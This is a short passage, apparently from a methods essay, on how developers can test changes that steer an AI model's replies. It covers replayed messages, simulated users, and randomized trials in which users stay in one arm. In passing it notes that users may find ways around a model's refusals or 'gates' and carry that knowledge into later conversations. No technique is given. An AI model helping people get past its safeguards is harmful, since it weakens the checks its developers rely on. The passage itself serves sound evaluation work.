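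Repeating a test helps least in long interactions. Once steering changes a reply, a real user may ask something different, give up or try a new way around a refusal. If developers replayed the user's old messages, the user would seem to be answering things the model never wrote. Developers can instead rerun simulated users that react to each new reply, but the results then depend on how closely the simulation matches real people.

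For these cases, developers need something closer to a clinical trial, in which they randomly assign real users to different arms and follow them over time. Each user should stay in the same arm throughout, because someone who learns to get past a gate in one conversation can use that knowledge in the next.
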